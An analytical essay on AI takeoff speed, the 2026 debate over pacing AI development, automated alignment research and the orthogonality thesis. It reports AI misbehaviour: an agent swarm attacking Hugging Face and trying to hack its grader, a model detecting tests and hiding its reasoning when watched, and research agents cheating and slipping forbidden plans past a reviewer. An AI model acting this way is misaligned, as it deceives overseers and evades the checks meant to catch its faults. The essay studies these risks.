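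The speed of the transition also doesn't determine how many projects are in the lead. Two companies with similar methods and chips could go through a fast takeoff at about the same time. A government could take over AI research, keep it secret and lead a slow takeoff alone. Tomasik, who expects a slow and widely shared takeoff, allows for such a secret government project but thinks its systems would still improve in small steps.

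### Time to find and correct errors

Companies correct an AI's behaviour in rounds. They train a model, test it, find something wrong and train it again. If a round takes three months, a three-year takeoff allows twelve rounds and a three-month takeoff allows one.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI is improving too fast for work on alignment to keep up. One of his reasons is an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

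The incident also illustrates how slower progress could help. People learned about the fault while the agents were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. The longer AI stays at that stage, the more faults people can discover before failures become catastrophic. In a fast takeoff, the first serious failure might come from a system that nobody could stop.

Extra time is less useful if people can't detect the faults. Luisa Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes safety tests on OpenAI's Astra model. Astra detected that it was being tested around half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it. Another six months of the same tests might have taught them little. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic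 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the time partly to improve testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

### Whether alignment methods survive a jump in capability

Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. A model far more capable than its raters could learn to satisfy them without doing what they wanted.

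Researchers can't test whether a training method prevents deception by using it on an AI that is too weak to deceive anyone. Amodei says slowing down AI development made little sense in 2023 for this reason. Models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a year of delay would help alignment research more now than it would have then.

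In a more gradual takeoff, each system would be only a little more capable than the last, so researchers could test an alignment method on the next system before relying on it for a much stronger one. But small errors could also build up over many steps. If each generation has a 1% chance of introducing an unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one after 50 generations is about 40%. Gradual progress therefore helps most if researchers compare each new system with the original goals as well as with its predecessor.

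### How many projects reach superintelligence

Whether one project gets far ahead depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. For example, a leader might be six months ahead of a rival that develops at the same pace. If takeoff lasts a month, the leader will have a superintelligence five months before the rival reaches human-level AI. If takeoff lasts five years, the leader will be only a tenth of the way through it when the rival reaches human level.

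A fast takeoff is more likely to produce a singleton. Much then depends on whether that one project gets alignment right. If several projects are at a similar level, a mistake by one need not determine the whole future.

Tomasik doubts that even a country with a monopoly on superintelligence would necessarily conquer the others. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union. However, AI could make a monopoly easier to keep, because it would allow far better surveillance than anyone had in the 1940s.

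He also thinks a slow takeoff might only postpone a singleton. Several AI systems could balance one another for a while, but competition is unstable, and eventually one faction might win or the factions might form a lasting agreement. A ruler who can reprogram its servants to want to obey has little to fear from rebellion. Even if a slower takeoff did not prevent a singleton, it would affect how the singleton arose and whose values it had.

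### Who gets to set the goals

Tomasik thinks the length of the takeoff may matter less than who controls the result. A few developers of a "seed AI", the system that starts improving itself, might decide its goals. In that case, people who want those goals to include reducing suffering should try to influence the developers, or the military and corporate leaders above them. If society as a whole shapes AI over a longer period, laws and public attitudes matter much more.

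A short takeoff favours the developers because political institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares these institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. Laws that take several years to pass would come too late to affect a one-year takeoff.

Giving more people a say in an AI's goals makes both unusually kind and unusually cruel goals less likely. Most societies permit factory farming, and most people have never considered whether a digital mind could suffer. A small group of developers might care about both more than the public does. But a small group could also be much crueller or more power-hungry than average, and an AI perfectly aligned with that group's wishes would carry them out. People who worry mainly about the worst outcomes therefore have a good reason to prefer involving more people, although this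 offers no protection against a form of suffering that nearly everyone ignores.

### Pressure to cut safety work

Rodriguez explains that companies that want to slow down keep going because any week they hold back, a rival can release a better model and win over their customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

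*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a July 2026 letter from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies. The employees wrote that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

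Companies that expect a fast takeoff are under more pressure to skip safety tests. A company can recover from a month's delay in an ordinary market, but during a fast takeoff it may believe that spending a month on tests would mean losing permanently. In a slow takeoff each delay matters less, but the race lasts longer, so companies are tempted to skip tests more often.

Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in these practices. He admits that this works better for a leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the safety benefit doesn't justify the acceleration,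 because even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence.

### Why a slower takeoff might be worse

A long takeoff gives more people access to dangerous systems, as methods leak, spies steal models and chips get cheaper. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building a powerful AI with badly wrong goals, the chance that at least one of ten projects does so is about 40%. If one does, the other nine might be able to contain its AI, but they would have much more trouble if that AI could design a virus and needed to succeed only once. If rival powers stay nearly equal for a long time, they also have more time to threaten and fight each other, and more reason to build AI for that purpose.

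Slowing down can also waste a careful project's lead. If the most careful company is six months ahead, it can use those six months for safety work just before its AI becomes superintelligent and still finish first. If it uses them earlier, a less careful company may catch up, leaving the first company no time to spare when its systems are most dangerous. Amodei accepts a version of this argument for countries. According to The Indian Express, he says no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips.

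A pause in training could make the eventual takeoff faster. Chipmakers could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding better algorithms, so a company could make years of progress very quickly once it resumed training.

The argument about lost leads is strong when one company slows down alone, but much weaker if all the leading projects slow down together. The argument about wider access applies even to coordinated slowdowns, unless governments also control chips and protect models from theft. On balance, a slower transition looks safer when the extra time comes late enough for people to study capable systems and less careful projects don't use it to catch up.

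### AI that does alignment research

AI could also speed up alignment research. If it accelerated safety as much as capability, a fast takeoff would be much less worrying.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can already do some of this research. Chen and Kirchner work with Anthropic, whose Claude models did the research. The team chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

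For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed the existing research. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results to build on each other's work.

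The score for each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, which discouraged the agents from fixing one symptom and neglecting the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's abilities in math, general knowledge or instruction following. They kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

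The top method for each fault beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced nearly every fault in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The humans had up to eight hours to develop each idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

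The comparison favored the AI agents. Unlike the humans, they could test a method and improve it based on the result. Each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised its score. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, which made the human result easy to beat. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a company could afford many attempts.

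In an early test on a much larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the same kind of automated audit both guided the search and produced the final score. The unfinished model was also only two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an eighth of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could align a far more capable successor.

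Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents used training data that imitated the tests or disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewer. None of the winning methods depended on cheating. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable researcher with bad goals might.

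A more basic limitation is that every task had a reliable measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to check. AIs doing this research could, even without trying to sabotage it, produce a convincing case that the next system is safe, containing an error that neither they nor humans notice. People would then be wrongly confident that they had succeeded, whereas an obvious failure would give them a reason to stop.

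Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If an experiment took three days instead of 30 minutes, the same computer could run only 1/144 as many experiments in a given period. Automated research can therefore offset some of the effects of a fast transition for faults that are known and quick to test, but work on the hardest faults could fall further behind capability.

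The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using well-aligned AIs to monitor misaligned ones and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that this plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

### The 2026 debate over pace

Amodei's September essay made the pace of development a subject of public dispute between the leading companies and their critics. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

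Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported the essay, but according to Outlook India, in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not slow recursive self-improvement inside the companies, and could make the eventual change look more sudden to everyone else. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

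The evidence of acceleration then grew stronger. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports this finding but objects that Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version of the study and that its spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. The employee opposes letting AI control the development of its successors, but worries that fear of self-improvement will lead governments to restrict ordinary uses of AI in research, which would harm medicine, economic growth and national security.

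In his November essay, Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company also postponed the main training of its next model until at least January.

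Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how long these measures would delay AI progress. His group, the AI Futures Project, models AI progress, and its median estimate is that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic used the 14-day version throughout the takeoff, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All the figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that the delays would be much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

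Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown, rather than one or two, to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. This differs sharply from his earlier view, which Tomasik quoted, that a rapid and unanticipated rise to superhuman AI was unlikely.

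Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, point out that the employees' letter depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good response. They are unsure about the risks, so they recommend preparations that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much alignment work remains. Amodei's plan makes sense if a year or two of work remains and Lifland's if many years remain, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much is left.

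### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is about how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares a world without it, where everyone eventually dies, with a gamble that could kill everyone or give them much longer lives. If people have 40 years left on average and superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it increases their life expectancy unless the chance of extinction is above about 97%.

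This doesn't mean that people should launch immediately, because waiting may reduce the risk. Bostrom's fuller models include the rate of safety progress and the quality of people's lives. The basic trade-off is visible in a much simpler calculation that counts only how many of today's people survive to enjoy a good outcome. About 0.75% of people die each year. If the risk of extinction starts at 20%, the best time to launch depends on how quickly safety work reduces it:

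| Annual reduction in the remaining risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately | 20% |
| 10% | After 10 years | 7% |
| 50% | After 4 years | 1.25% |

The longest delay makes sense when safety work makes steady but not rapid progress. If it achieves almost nothing, waiting only means that more people die in the meantime, and if it works very quickly, a few years are enough. In many of Bostrom's cases, the best plan is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This fits Amodei's view that time is more valuable once there are capable systems to study. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

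The model omits outcomes worse than death. Superintelligence could keep people alive in misery, for example under rulers who had aligned it with themselves. If launching gave a 75% chance of 1,400 good years, a 20% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of 1,400 terrible years, and each terrible year were as bad as 20 good years are good, its expected value would be minus 350 good years. Without the terrible outcome, launching would be worth far more than the 40 years people already have.

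Bostrom leaves out such possibilities because he is examining only ordinary considerations for people who already exist. But this scope also excludes future people and digital minds, who make up nearly all of the possible victims in discussions of astronomical suffering. His model can help someone decide whether to risk their own life for a longer one, but not whether an earlier launch would reduce suffering overall.

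### From better alignment to less suffering

More time would probably improve the chance that a superintelligence has the values its makers intended, provided that they used the time well and kept the technology from less careful developers. Success would reduce suffering only if the intended values led to less suffering than the alternatives.

Slowing down might also turn some complete failures into near misses, where an AI gets its values almost right but makes an error that is worse than failing outright. In a hypothetical example, a fast takeoff has a 40% chance of producing the intended values, a 10% chance of a near miss and a 50% chance of an AI indifferent to people. For a slower takeoff, the chances are 70%, 15% and 15%. If the three outcomes contain 1, 20 and 3 units of suffering, the slower takeoff raises expected suffering from 3.9 to 4.15 units, even though alignment succeeds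 more often. If the indifferent AI would cause 10 units instead of 3, the slower takeoff lowers expected suffering from 7.4 to 5.2 units.

Delay also prolongs suffering that a well-aligned superintelligence could have ended, such as that caused by disease and factory farming. If the superintelligence would instead spread factory farming to other planets, delay would not prolong suffering in this way and would give people more time to change the values they were about to give it.

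## Whether greater intelligence brings concern for suffering

If a superintelligence came to care about suffering simply because it was intelligent, mistakes in its original goals would matter much less, since it would correct them itself. It might also refuse to spread factory farming to other planets, even if its makers wanted it to. Believers in moral convergence expect something like this because they think sufficiently intelligent agents would come to hold the same, correct moral views. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone would not guarantee concern for suffering.

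### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom argues that an agent of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. For example, a superintelligence could devote all its ability to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long if it could change itself. Neither exception is a reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind.

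The words "in principle" are just as important. Bostrom claims that almost every combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, not that people could easily give a superintelligence any goal they chose. He also thinks an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but someone could reject that engineering claim and still accept the thesis.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often confuse the claim that an intelligent system could have bad goals with the claim that there is a substantial chance it would, or even that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that there is little or no relationship between the two. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. The samples are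 tiny, but the difference between the claims is large, because an outcome can be possible and still too unlikely to plan for, such as a fair coin landing heads fifty times in a row.

Intelligence and good goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want AI that people can live with, so they will try to build it. That would make good goals more common, but because of the developers' efforts, not the AI's intelligence. The essay also suggests that an AI might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some social feelings. That would link understanding itself to concern, though perhaps weakly, since people have social feelings and still run factory farms.

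### The argument for moral convergence

The case for convergence has three steps:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.

If all three claims are true, a superintelligence would act morally whatever goals its makers gave it. This would reduce suffering only if the moral truths included a strong reason to prevent it. If it were true that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, a perfectly moral AI might create suffering to punish them.

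The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he is sceptical of it but thinks it could be true. If it is, he thinks most of his own reasons for expecting an AI to keep a bad goal would fail.

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes the argument more tempting. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, but when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs about the calendar or about who will feel the pain.

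Parfit considered the man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays irrational. If he was right, a preference can be mistaken even when it rests on no factual error, and a fully rational agent would not have such a preference. Believers in convergence can extend the example to other people. They can argue that the day on which a pain occurs is no reason to ignore it, and that perhaps the fact that somebody else feels it is no reason either. A superintelligence that understood this would stop ignoring the pain of others.

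Bostrom uses the same man to defend the orthogonality thesis. He takes no position on whether the man is irrational, because either way the man could be brilliant at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. The man already knows every relevant fact, so more information would not change what he cares about. For that to change, he would have to respond to reasons that currently don't move him, and he could become a much better planner without doing so.

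### Where the argument can fail

Many philosophers deny that there are moral truths, a view called anti-realism. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. About 26% favoured anti-realism, while about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that moral truths exist. If the anti-realists are right, a superintelligence would have no moral truths to discover. It could still care about suffering, but only because its training or design had led it to.

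Moral truths might also exist but be out of reach. A believer in convergence can compare them to mathematical truths, which nobody can see or touch but which any superintelligence would surely know. However, a false mathematical belief usually ends up contradicting something else, so a careful thinker can find it. Parfit's man never contradicts himself. Two agents could each reason their way to more consistent moral views without coming any closer to agreement. Bostrom adds that an agent might reason perfectly about means and ends but lack some other faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts.

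The last step requires a link between moral belief and motivation. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If so, a superintelligence's beliefs about torture would not by themselves lead it to prevent any. Moral internalists, in the version relevant here, think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Some explain this by saying that the judgement is itself partly a desire. Externalists think that a person can make such a judgement and be completely unmoved.

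The argument for convergence needs both realism and internalism. In the survey that Dung cites, 41% of metaethicists favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27% of metaethicists in the survey would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung notes that realists seem more likely than others to be externalists. Although this doesn't make the argument wrong, it does mean that the argument depends on a controversial combination of views.

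Many internalists also hold a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence need not be either. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation, because an AI could be somewhat motivated by its moral judgements and still want something else more.

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and finds that it still gives no protection. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but feel no motivation to follow it. An amoralist could even be a professor of ethics. Strong internalists accept that such people exist, but say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong is not making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because she uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong.

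Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist would conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not have prevented the killing. Strong internalism makes the link between moral judgement and motivation true by definition, so we can still doubt whether a superintelligence would ever make moral judgements that motivate it in this way.

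### Why an AI might keep a bad goal

Häggström describes how a paperclip maximiser might consider replacing its goal with preserving ecosystems. Because its only goal while deciding is still to make paperclips, it would judge each option by how many paperclips would result, and it would nearly always find that keeping its present goal leads to more. Dung compares this to someone who wants their football team to win and therefore has no reason to start supporting the other side.

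There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the paperclip maximiser's source code and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. The stronger AI promises to build and maintain 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser obeys, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would then get the most paperclips by changing its goal. Bostrom mentions gentler cases, such as an agent that makes itself want to keep its promises so that others will trust it. The new goal in such cases depends on what other agents demand, which may have nothing to do with morality.

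Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular. He assumes that an AI judges every possible change by its present goal, but believers in convergence deny this about agents that have discovered moral truth. His account explains how a bad goal could survive reflection, but it can't prove that one would.

People do change their deepest goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that the human goals comparable to an AI's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of, and that humans may work differently from AI. People also usually have many goals and revise one because it conflicts with others. An AI with only one final goal would have no such conflict. An AI with a confused mixture of goals might change them a good deal on reflection, but the result would depend on which goals it started with.

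Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out possibilities between complete freedom and complete convergence. Reflection might lead each superintelligence to one of several stable goals, depending on where it started. Developers would then have less choice of goals than Bostrom's thesis allows, but would still have to start the AI close enough to a good one.

### The charge that "intelligence" has two meanings

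Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how arguments about AI risk use the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In their reconstruction, the standard argument combines this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens human existence.

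Müller and Cannon accept both premises, each under its best interpretation, but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. When people imagine AI escaping control, they are thinking of general intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level. Bostrom's thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one already has. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

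They then try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons, so an AI with greater general intelligence should be able to do this too, and the claim that it could have any goal looks doubtful. An AI with only instrumental intelligence, such as a chess program that can beat every human player but has no information about the world beyond the board, might never get out of control.

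Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. In the usual account of AI risk, the program could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but it could never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

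Häggström replies that an AI can consider a thought without accepting it. A superintelligence could certainly consider the idea that some things matter more than Go. Whether it would accept the idea depends on whether it is true, since greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "matters more to me", the Go-playing AI is right to reject the idea. If it refers to a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's goals, Müller and Cannon's argument needs moral realism.

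Dung's simpler answer is that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might reason about morality better than any human philosopher and be able to say exactly what it ought to do, yet still want only to make paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but would have no motive to change it.

This reply removes the double meaning, because both premises can be about general intelligence, including excellent moral reasoning, as long as moral reasoning doesn't determine what an agent wants. Müller and Cannon anticipate this kind of reply and ask whether anyone can have moral insight without moral motivation. Their objection then depends on the same disputed link between insight and motivation as the argument for convergence. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people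 designed or used it badly.

### Evidence that intelligence and morality go together

Greater intelligence might make good goals more likely, even if it can't guarantee them. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning how the world works and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities.

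Dung also considers a historical argument in a short summary of his article. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg is an exception. This is weak evidence that greater intelligence brings concern for suffering. The Nazi government persecuted Jewish scientists, so many of its opponents had reasons that required no special moral insight. The scientists also all had human emotions and upbringings, which an AI might lack.

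Current methods of building AI offer some evidence on the other side. In reinforcement learning, a system gets better at earning a reward that its developers have specified. Dung notes that developers can choose almost any reward and train a system to pursue it very well. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, because that scored higher than playing the game properly, and their skill did not lead them away from this pointless behavior.

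However, such programs are skilled at one narrow task. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a superintelligence's wide-ranging ability using any reward they chose. Perhaps only some rewards would produce that ability, and those might limit the goals the superintelligence could have. That limit would not help much unless the remaining goals were good ones.

### Whether understanding pain means caring about it

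Pearce thinks IQ tests leave out a kind of understanding. Some sociopaths score highly on these tests and know that their victims suffer, so he agrees that intelligence and benevolence look unrelated at first. But someone can know how another mind processes information without knowing what its experiences are like. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, uses "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind that has mastered both kinds of knowledge.

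Pearce starts from the claim that nobody fully understands a pain without feeling how bad it is. He compares a full-spectrum superintelligence to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see another person touched. In his view, a mind with a perfected form of this ability would experience every creature's pain as its own, and so would have the same reason to stop it. He considers the ordinary sense that the world centres on oneself a factual error. Evolution favoured this error because it helped our ancestors reproduce, he argues, and a sufficiently intelligent mind would correct it.

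Knowing about pain doesn't have to mean caring about it. A torturer, for example, needs to know what hurts. Pearce would say that the torturer's knowledge is incomplete, but an AI could have all the knowledge it needs without any feeling. G Gordon Worley III objected in a comment on Pearce's essay that human empathy reuses the machinery with which we model ourselves. An AI might model other minds in a completely different way. It could predict everything a person would say and do when burned without feeling anything itself.

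Pearce can accept this, since he thinks digital computers feel nothing anyway. He imagines an unfeeling machine that fills the universe with bliss or misery, depending on its program, without understanding what it is doing. He claims such a machine would not be a full-spectrum superintelligence. But it could still far exceed people at planning, science and strategy, which is enough to make it dangerous. Pearce and Bostrom could both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of mind.

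Even a mind that shares others' feelings may not relieve their suffering. Someone who feels another's pain has a reason to make the feeling stop, but they could do that by helping, looking away or killing the sufferer painlessly. A superintelligence that could edit itself might switch off its own empathy. Pearce's best answer is that it would then understand less and would know this, but it might still prefer ignorance to feeling all the pain in the world.

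### What a moral superintelligence might do

Pearce doesn't expect a benevolent superintelligence to be especially friendly to humans. He doubts it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to exist in their present form, and thinks it might turn the matter in people's bodies into something much happier. Concern for suffering could therefore lead an AI to do things that most people would fight to prevent.

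Häggström takes a similar example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In it, the true morality requires everyone to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that followed it would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from optimal for this, so the superintelligence would kill us all. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI leaves the Milky Way to humans and animals and converts the rest of the accessible universe.

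In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, a thought experiment about suffering, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that people recognise as their superior in ethics as well as science. It is altruistic and respects the values its makers gave it. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, so people should not have children.

The imagined AI studies sentient life and finds that it contains far more suffering and frustration than the creatures notice, because they evolved to deceive themselves. It also finds that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks. Most people already sense this when they feel that helping someone in misery matters more than making a happy person happier. The AI concludes that it should minimise suffering instead of maximising happiness. Because it knows that nobody can suffer from never having existed, it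 decides that it would be best if no more self-conscious beings came into existence on Earth.

Metzinger expects that people would go to war with such an AI. He attributes this to "existence bias", our tendency to do almost anything to stay alive, whether or not life is good for us. The AI would not have to kill anyone, since anti-natalists generally want humanity to end peacefully by having no more children. Suffering on Earth would still end when the last creature that could feel died.

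Metzinger presents all this as a tool for thinking and assigns it no probability. He also doesn't assume that there are moral truths, because his AI only tries to make human values consistent. He admits that the claim about how much creatures suffer could be false, or that people could make it false by changing their brains. In an alternative scenario, the AI helps people make this change so that they can live without suffering. Even then, he thinks the AI might be unable to end the suffering of wild animals.

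The case for ending life is weaker if an AI could remove suffering and leave the inhabitants alive. An AI that cared only about suffering would have no reason to prefer an empty planet to one whose inhabitants never suffered. An AI that also gave any weight to what people want would choose the inhabited planet. Either AI would have a reason to prefer extinction only if it couldn't remove suffering reliably enough, or if removing it would take so long that too many creatures suffered in the meantime.

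Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, doubts that there is one correct way to ask an AI to "solve ethics". Its makers would first have to decide what they meant. If the AI inferred values from people's choices, it would never conclude that their attachment to life was a bias. If it instead worked out what people would want after more thought, the answer would depend on how it resolved each person's inner conflicts. The AI could reach an anti-natalist conclusion only if its makers' instructions allowed it.

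Gloor's point explains why better reasoning might not produce agreement. Metzinger's AI treats the wish to go on living as a bias, while most people count it among their values. No measurement of brains could show which view is right. People would have to decide beforehand whether to let an AI overrule them on this, and forbidding it to do so would also prevent it from correcting real moral blind spots.

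### Tests of values in language models

Researchers can test whether more capable language models have more coherent values, and whether those values are kinder. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and made each model choose the one it preferred. To reduce the effect of wording and order, they repeated questions and swapped the options.

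From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that expresses how strongly the model favours it. Because models don't always answer the same way, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If x and y have the same average, the model chooses each half the time. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it chooses the one with the higher average 84% of the time.

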